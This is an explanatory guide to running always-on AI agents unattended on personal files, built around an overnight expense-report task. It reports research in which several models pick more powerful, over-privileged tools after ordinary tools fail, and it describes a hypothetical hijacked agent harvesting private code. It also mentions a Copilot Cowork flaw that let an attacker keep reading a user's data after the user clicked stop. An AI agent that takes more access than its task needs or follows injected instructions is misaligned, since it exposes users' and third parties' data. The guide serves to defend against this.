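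A sleeping laptop can't normally send files to any of these products. Copilot Cowork can still open a receipt that OneDrive copied to Microsoft's servers before the laptop was closed.

OpenAI also launched always-on agents called dots in September 2026 to pursue users' goals across apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October to a waitlist of Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet looks for work itself, so the user doesn't have to start each task. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* reports that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours and prepares a morning briefing. International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* adds that Duet has its own browser and cloud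 computer, and can connect to more than 6,000 apps and plugins.

Duet asks for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It can't trade securities or transfer money between accounts, even with the user's permission. These limits cover most actions that are hard to undo, but not how much Duet reads. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* notes that some security professionals advise people to share less with such agents.

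Duet also inherits the app connections already on the user's Claude account. Someone who connected a work mailbox for a single job in March could give Duet access to it in October without thinking about it. Users should remove old connections before joining the preview.

### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

#### Nobody answers the prompts

An approval prompt is of little use while the user is asleep. Help Net Security's *Claude Cowork turns your phone into a remote control for AI work* (2026) describes how a cloud session sends the prompt to the user's phone and resumes work after the user answers. If a scheduled task needs a connector that always requires approval, the task may wait for the user or finish without that connector.

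Anthropic suggests preventing these delays in Claude Code's local scheduled tasks by running the task once, watching for prompts and selecting "always allow" for each one. The saved approvals apply to every later run, including runs on different files. The user can revoke them in the task's Always allowed panel.

Some combinations of approval mode and tool settings let Claude send a message without asking you first, although Anthropic promises in its launch post for the cloud version that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." For any tool an unattended job can do without, "Blocked" is a better setting than "Needs approval" because the job won't stall waiting for your answer, and you won't have to make a decision on your phone while half awake.

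#### Errors build on one another

An agent that takes one action every 20 seconds takes 1,440 actions during the eight hours its user sleeps. If each action had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing damage, which is an invented rate, the chance of at least one damaging action that night would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,440, or about 13%. Over five such nights, it would be about 51%.

An agent's mistakes aren't independent, because it bases each action on the results of earlier ones. If it mistakes the original receipts for copies, it may overwrite all of them. If damaging actions always came in groups of ten, with their average number unchanged, the chance of a bad night would fall to about 1.4%, but each bad night would involve at least ten of them.

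A mistake can do more harm if the user discovers it late. If the agent makes its first mistake at a random point in the eight hours, it has on average four hours and 720 actions left before the user wakes up. The expense report needs only about 93 minutes, since 140 receipts at two actions each take 280 actions. At the same invented rate, the chance of damage in that time would be 2.8%. If the agent is still working at 4 a.m., something has probably gone wrong, so a two-hour limit would stop it without interrupting a normal run.

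#### A failed run can look successful

An agent can also fail without an obvious error. Yam News' *Claude Cowork新任務改在雲端，本機檔案仍需桌面程式* reports that in September, regular Claude tasks run by Adam Argaman, founder of the software company Outloop, showed as successful, but the files they should have produced were missing. The tasks relied on a project folder and tools on a Mac. This is one company's account, but it shows why a user should open the finished file instead of trusting the status.

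Cloud sessions can also fail. On 28 August, a problem at one of Anthropic's cloud providers disrupted Cowork for almost three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026). Some sessions couldn't start and others disconnected partway through. Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Cowork Mobile*, had a briefing run in the cloud at 6 a.m. and read it later on his phone, but he was unsure whether he could rely on such tasks every night because one might fail silently.

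#### Access and copies outlast the task

When a job ends, its folder connection, saved approvals and app sign-ins can remain. The next session, or an attacker who gets hostile instructions into that session, may use them for something else. Owners are also more likely to forget what a scheduled job can reach the longer it runs.

Copies of local files also remain on the provider's servers. When the user deletes a session, Anthropic deletes the copies Cowork fetched, but its backend systems may take up to 30 days to remove the task. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* warns that working files Claude doesn't hand back are lost after the session ends, so a user who runs a report overnight should ask for the spreadsheet itself, not just a summary.

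### The case for running the agent in the cloud

A cloud session can be safer than a local one because its commands don't run on the user's machine. Anthropic creates a separate sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards. If the agent ran `rm -rf ~` there by mistake, it would delete the sandbox's home folder, not the user's. Several of the worst file losses on people's own computers came from commands like this.

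The sandbox also can't reach the user's home or office network. Its internet traffic passes through a filter that code in the sandbox can't change, and the sign-in tokens for connectors stay outside the sandbox. In a local Cowork session, the agent loop runs directly on the computer, and the app's own permission checks limit which files it can open. The user can stop a cloud session from a phone, but may have to get back to the computer to stop a local agent.

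Anthropic acknowledges that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. A cloud session can still change real files in a connected folder through the desktop app and act through email and other connectors.

For the expense report, the safest way to use the cloud is probably to upload copies of the receipts and connect no local folder. The agent then cannot reach the laptop's disk, and the job can finish with the lid closed. But Anthropic holds copies of all 140 receipts until the user deletes the session and the retention period ends. Someone whose receipts include medical bills may reasonably prefer to run the job locally on a computer kept awake, although the model will still receive the text it reads.

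### Starting an unattended task

Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that access sensitive files, send messages, make purchases or take other actions that are hard to undo. Scheduling an expense report partly goes against this advice because receipts are financial documents, so the user should give the agent as few as possible.

1. Limit the files. Upload copies of this week's receipts, or connect only the `Expense job` folder. Check that all 140 are there. If the agent needs the folder, leave the laptop open, awake and plugged in.
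2. Remove irreversible actions. Block tools for sending, paying and deleting, turn off computer use, and ask for a draft of any email. Make a backup before connecting a folder.
3. Watch one complete run. Do this during the day with the same settings, and refuse any permanent approval that covers more than this job needs.
4. Set a time limit. Cowork's form for scheduled tasks has no field for a maximum running time, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.
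5. Ask for a record. The report should list each receipt it used and each one it couldn't read. In the morning, compare that list with the folder and the session's own history, then sort the folder by modification date to find unexpected changes.

The user can enforce the time limit by scheduling a shutdown. After saving any open work, they can run `sudo shutdown -h +120` on a Mac or `shutdown /s /t 7200` on Windows to turn the computer off in two hours. The shutdown ends a local session and cuts a cloud session off from local folders. The cloud session continues, so the user should also set a phone alarm as a reminder to stop the session if it is still running.

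An instruction such as "stop after two hours" is worth including, but the agent may misjudge the time or ignore it.

### Stopping an agent completely

If an agent is damaging files, the user should first stop the session in the app. Turning off the Wi-Fi cuts a cloud session off from the laptop's files, but the session can still act on email and online drives. In a local session, losing the connection stops a model on the provider's servers from requesting more actions, but a delete command that has already started will continue. If the stop button doesn't work, the user should shut the computer down.

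After the immediate danger has passed, the user can remove the agent's remaining ways to act:

1. End every session. In Cowork, stop the task, save any results and then delete it, because reopening an old session can restore its folder permissions. For Claude Code, run `claude agents`, select each background session and press Ctrl+X. Pressing it again within two seconds also deletes the session from the list.
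2. Pause or delete schedules. In Claude, open Scheduled in the sidebar, and check the Code tab as well. Do this before restarting the computer, since opening the app can trigger a catch-up run.
3. Disconnect the folders. Remove them in the agent's app, then take away the app's access in the operating system's settings.
4. Quit the background services. Closing a window isn't enough, so quit the desktop app and stop any service that restarts the agent.
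5. Revoke the sign-ins. Disconnect each connector in the agent's settings, then remove the agent from the list of connected apps in the Google, Microsoft or other account. Delete any access keys created for it.

If an OpenClaw gateway runs under pm2, `pm2 stop` followed by the gateway's name stops it but keeps it on pm2's list. `pm2 delete` with the same name removes it from the list. The user should then run `pm2 save --force`, or pm2 may reload the old list when the computer restarts. If OpenClaw installed its own service, `openclaw gateway stop` stops it, and `openclaw gateway uninstall` removes it. Scheduled jobs can also start the agent. Task Scheduler shows them on Windows, and `crontab -l` lists them on a Mac or Linux. Anyone who turned off sleep on a Mac should turn it back on with `sudo pmset -a disablesleep 0`.

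Revoking the agent's sign-ins in the Google or Microsoft account matters because it works even if the app's own controls fail. In the flaw that PromptArmor found in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an attacker could keep reading a user's emails and files after the user clicked stop.

Finally, the user should let the next scheduled time pass with the computer awake, then check the run history. No new run should appear. If the user plans to keep the app, they should reopen it, start a new session and ask for the contents of the test file by its full path. The request should fail, or at least produce a new permission prompt, which the user should refuse.

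## Why access widens over time, and how to keep it tied to the task

After revoking an agent's access, the user must decide how much to restore for the next job. Suppose the Friday expense report stalls one week because a receipt is still in Downloads, and the next because last quarter's spending categories are in another folder. Each time, the user can give the agent only the missing file or open the whole folder to it. Opening the folder is quicker and prevents the same interruption next week. After a few months, the agent may have access to most of the laptop, even though the user never decided to allow that.

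Experience does little to stop users from widening access. They notice the interruptions from limited access every week, but harm from wide access may take years to appear. If wide access added a 10% yearly chance of a serious loss, nine in ten users would get through the first year unharmed, and 59% would get through five. Most of them would reasonably conclude that the access had done them no harm.

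People also rarely remove access that isn't causing trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more access than they needed.

Companies have their own reasons to encourage wide access, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask for files looks worse than one that finishes the job. When Google added computer use to its Mac app on 19 November, TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* called Google slightly late because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic already offered similar features. Google has also made its agents available to more people. In July, linking local folders to Gemini Spark required a subscription costing at least $99 a month, MacRumors reported. Computer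 use is available on plans that start at $4.99, according to Infobae's *Gemini de Google ya puede manejar una Mac* (2026).

### The case for broad access

In *The tension between local and cloud agents*, Vivek Haldar compares a cloud agent to a new hotel room and a local agent to one's own home, which is messier but contains everything its owner might need. He thinks the two would differ little if the agent only worked inside one project folder. A local agent is more useful to him because it can look through Downloads and Documents, find unfinished work in other projects, use a browser that is already signed in, and connect to other computers with his keys.

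An agent with wider access can also build on earlier work. Haldar's agent compiles a daily news brief and avoids repeating stories because it can read a folder containing all the previous briefs. An agent with similar access could find a missing hotel invoice, while one with narrower access would need the user to locate it first.

Some of these benefits don't need broad access, though. The news brief needs one folder of old briefs, and Haldar keeps his agent's skills and memories in another. A user could connect only those two folders. The signed-in browser and the keys are much riskier, because they let the agent act on accounts and computers that folder limits don't cover.

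Haldar argues that giving a cloud agent the same access would be expensive and a privacy nightmare. A local agent only partly avoids the privacy problem, because its model usually runs on the provider's servers too.

### Google's planned full-access setting for Gemini

Google has been preparing a setting that would give Gemini most of what Haldar describes. ITPro's *New Google Gemini setting could give AI tool broad access* reported in early October that the AI news tracker TestingCatalog had found it under "Additional sandbox options". With the setting on, Gemini could read, create, change or delete files anywhere on a Mac, including other people's files and files outside its connected folders. It could also send data over the network without approval for each connection, and act through Mail, Safari and Messages.

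Gemini would still request confirmation before buying something, creating an account, accepting legal terms or changing sensitive information about the user. That list doesn't include deleting a file or sending a message. macOS would presumably still protect some data until the user also granted Full Disk Access.

The setting had probably not launched by late November. ITPro reported that Google hadn't enabled it and had given no date. In its launch post for computer use, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, Google doesn't mention the setting and promises that users choose which apps Gemini can access. Infobae reported on the same launch that Gemini sees only the folders a user connects.

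Even with those limits, Google warns that Gemini may permanently delete files or share them with others, although the company designed it to ask first. Google also advises against including public cloud storage in the connected folders, because Gemini could share data there.

Gemini makes temporary copies of files it changes, which TechRadar presents as protection against losing everything on the Mac. The copies disappear when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours, so a user who notices on Monday that Gemini overwrote a report on Friday can no longer restore it from the copy.

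Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that AI companies want this kind of access because they are short of training data. ITPro offers no evidence that Google would train models on these files, and the setting would make sense even if Google only wanted the agent to complete more tasks.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose narrow access causes six interruptions a week and each takes two minutes. That adds up to 12 minutes a week, or 10.4 hours a year. Suppose also that a serious loss would cost the user 200 hours, or five full working weeks. If broad access raises the yearly chance of that loss by Δ*p*, its expected cost is 200 × Δ*p* hours a year. Broad access saves time overall when:

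200 × Δ*p* < 10.4, or Δ*p* < 0.052

So it pays unless it adds more than 5.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of the loss. All of these inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Assumption changed | Hours saved per year | Cost of a loss, in hours | Added risk at which broad access stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 200 | 5.2 points |
| Each interruption takes 30 seconds | 2.6 | 200 | 1.3 points |
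| One interruption a week | 1.7 | 200 | 0.9 points |
| The loss is five times as costly | 10.4 | 1,000 | 1.0 point |
| A backup limits the loss to 20 hours | 10.4 | 20 | 52 points |

Nobody has measured the added risk, but the accidental deletions reported so far suggest it is well below 5.2 points for most people, at least for deletions. The calculation would therefore often favour broad access. A good backup strengthens that case, though only for deleted files.

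However, the calculation leaves out other people. A laptop may hold a friend's messages, a client's contract or a relative's medical results. Those people share the risk of a leak but save none of the 10.4 hours, and most of them don't know that an agent can read their data.

It also assumes that hours can make up for any loss, which isn't true of family photos with no other copy. Losing 200 hours at once, perhaps just before a deadline, can do more harm than losing the same time two minutes at a time.

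Broad access has some advantages. An agent that stops to ask for permission at midnight may sit idle until morning, and an agent that can search widely may find something the user had forgotten.

The calculation also assumes that access is all or nothing. If four of the six weekly interruptions concern the same two small folders, connecting those folders saves 6.9 hours a year. Opening the rest of the laptop saves only another 3.5 hours but adds most of the risk, and it stops being worthwhile once it adds 1.7 points of risk. It therefore makes sense to connect only the folders that cause the most interruptions.

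### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

An agent sometimes uses more access than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the user's calendar, which the agent could answer with a tool that reads only the calendar or with a broader one that also opens emails and files.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The agent then had up to five turns to retry, try another ordinary tool or switch to a powerful one. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

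Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, but after trying one ordinary tool it switched to a powerful one in 13 tasks, and after trying two it switched in 35.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests reduced its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

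*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks. It also counted cases in which an agent used a powerful tool after trying every ordinary tool once, since retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Including these cases made a large difference for some models. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool too early in 18.0% of tasks, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

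They then tested whether labels or instructions would help. The labels showed whether each tool could read, write or administer, with a cost from 1 to 10. The instruction told the model to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were:

| What the model received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
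|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed switches to a powerful tool, while the instruction prevented more of them. Labels about response times, which are unrelated to privilege, didn't reduce early switching in any of the eight models.

These tests were harsher than normal work because every ordinary tool failed at first. Without those errors, two smaller Qwen models used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. A single model's rate can also vary between studies. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up.

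The tools were simulated and mostly belonged to business systems, so the results apply only loosely to personal files. The closest category is probably opening more data than a task needs. In the original study, GPT-5.2 did this in 10.1% of the relevant tasks and Qwen3.5-397B did in 31.3%.

For the expense report, the user can add: "If something fails, retry it once, then stop and tell me. Don't use a broader tool or another folder." In the follow-up, the least-privilege instruction raised the share of tasks GPT-5.2 finished without using a powerful tool from 50.9% to 68.9%. Blocking the powerful tools is more reliable because the agent then can't choose them.

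### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose lending an agent extra access that expires by itself and costs more as it becomes more dangerous. They call this elastic least privilege. Their example is a programming agent, but it would work like this for the receipts:

1. The user sets a baseline, which the agent always has. Here it is reading the receipts and writing in an output folder.
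2. The user sets an envelope, which is everything the agent may ever request, and a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations. The main one is untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out.
3. When the agent asks for more, software outside the model calculates a price. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or permissions 9.
4. The software lends the access for a limited time, up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return it early.
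5. The agent pays for each minute from a budget that slowly refills. If the budget runs out, the software withdraws all the extra access. Requests the budget can't cover go to the user.
6. The software looks for patterns across many jobs. It proposes adding access the agent keeps borrowing to the baseline, and removing baseline access the agent has stopped using. The user decides.

The price per minute of borrowed access is *s* × Σ(*h* × *w*), summed over each piece of access. For each piece, *w* is its weight and *h* is a penalty that starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden three-element combination already present. This makes *s* 1.5 when one element is present and 3 when two are. The software refuses any request that would add the third.

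On Friday, the session already contains untrusted content because the receipts come from other people. If the agent asks to read a folder of bank statements to check a payment, the session then has two of the three elements, and read access uses 3 units of the budget a minute. Giving up access after four minutes uses 12 units instead of the 180 that an hour would use. If the agent then asks to email the report, the software refuses however much budget is left, and the user has to send it. Giving up access to the bank statements first doesn't change this, because their text may still be in the model's context.

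In the researchers' hypothetical example, a hijacked programming agent tries to collect and publish private code. It gains access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing anything. The researchers chose these numbers to show how the system would behave and report no measured results.

The proposal would be hard to apply to a laptop. It requires every route to the files to go through the software that grants temporary access, but connectors, the browser and the terminal often have their own routes. Someone also has to label the data correctly. GitHub already marks projects as public or private, but a bank statement in the Downloads folder has no such label.

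Time limits also protect private files less than they seem to, because an agent can copy a document in seconds. The ceiling would protect the bank statements better than the 60-minute limit. The prices may not influence the agent much either, since in the follow-up study labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

### Task-based permission scoping

Another approach is to predict what a job needs before it starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system for companies that grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

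1. The permission is on a fixed list for the employee's department.
2. A classifier reads the task description and predicts that the task needs it.
3. It doesn't form a forbidden pair with another permission, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests.

The classifier makes its prediction before the agent opens any files, so hidden text in a receipt can't change it, but an attacker who can influence the task description still could.

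Noyan used 600 artificial office tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 types of permission. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5 six examples instead of training it.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a necessary permission |
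|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Simple word-frequency method | 33% | 43% |

With only 100 test tasks, RoBERTa-large's true rates could plausibly be from 16% to 32% for unnecessary permissions and from 14% to 30% for wrong denials. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should wrongly deny something in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary (a precision of at least 0.90). No setting met both conditions.

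Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the access, weighted by risk, of an agent that has all 15 permissions for every task. The department lists alone removed 27.9%. These results sound better than they are because the measure also counts removing permissions the task needed as an improvement.

The forbidden pairs added nothing while the classifier was working. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, they reduced access in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

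None of the test tasks included an attack, and the classifier trained on the same departments it was tested on. A person at home has no department list or written company policy for the system to use. The permissions were also broad, such as reading a database or email. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants in one configuration, and Noyan argues that it should be split by data sensitivity. Permission to read the Documents folder has the same problem, since it covers both a takeaway menu and a tax return.

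The user already knows which folder the Friday report requires, so there is no need to predict it. Scoping could help more with varied, one-off jobs if the agent asked the user about a wrong denial instead of failing the task. If each question took two minutes, 21 wrong denials per 100 tasks would take 42 minutes.

### A review routine

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with its access, step in while it is working and contest the result. It finds few documented systems that reliably keep agents within what a person delegated while making their actions traceable and open to challenge. Until more systems do this, users can get some of the same protection by keeping their own record.

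#### Give every grant an end date

If an agent doesn't offer time-limited permissions as Muse does, the user can set a calendar reminder to turn off access before clicking Allow. The reminder should include the name of the folder or connector and where to turn it off. For the expense report, access should end on Friday, once the user has checked the report.

#### Share one file at a time

If the agent needs a file from another folder, the user should copy that file into the job folder rather than give the agent access to the other folder. To keep the agent from stopping each time this happens, the request can say, "If you need a file from somewhere else, add it to a list with the reason and carry on with the rest."

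The user can then answer all the requests together. If one five-minute review replaces six two-minute interruptions, narrow access takes 4.3 hours of the user's time a year instead of 10.4. Broad access would then stop being worthwhile once it added 2.2 percentage points of risk.

#### Compare grants with use every month

Once a month, the user should list everything the agent can reach and check it against the agent's session history. The list should include connectors, saved approvals and scheduled tasks, as well as folders opened through a picker, which macOS doesn't show in System Settings. An invented example might look like this:

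| Access | Original reason | Used in the past month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Expense job` folder | Friday report | Every Friday | Reconnect only for each report |
| Downloads | One missing receipt in March | No | Remove |
| Email connector | Hotel invoices | Once | Remove, and save the next invoice by hand |
| Full Disk Access | Finding an old contract | No record | Remove |
| Permission to run any Python command | Making the spreadsheet | Every Friday | Replace with approval for one script |

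If there is no record that the access was used, the user should remove it. If that turns out to be a mistake, the user will usually only have to answer another prompt. At ten minutes a month, the check takes two hours a year. It is also worth doing after a major update, which may add options such as Gemini's full-access setting.

Regular use doesn't prove that the agent needs the access, because it may be using a broad tool when a narrow one would do. The user can turn off one permission that seems unnecessary before a Friday run and leave it off if the report is still complete.
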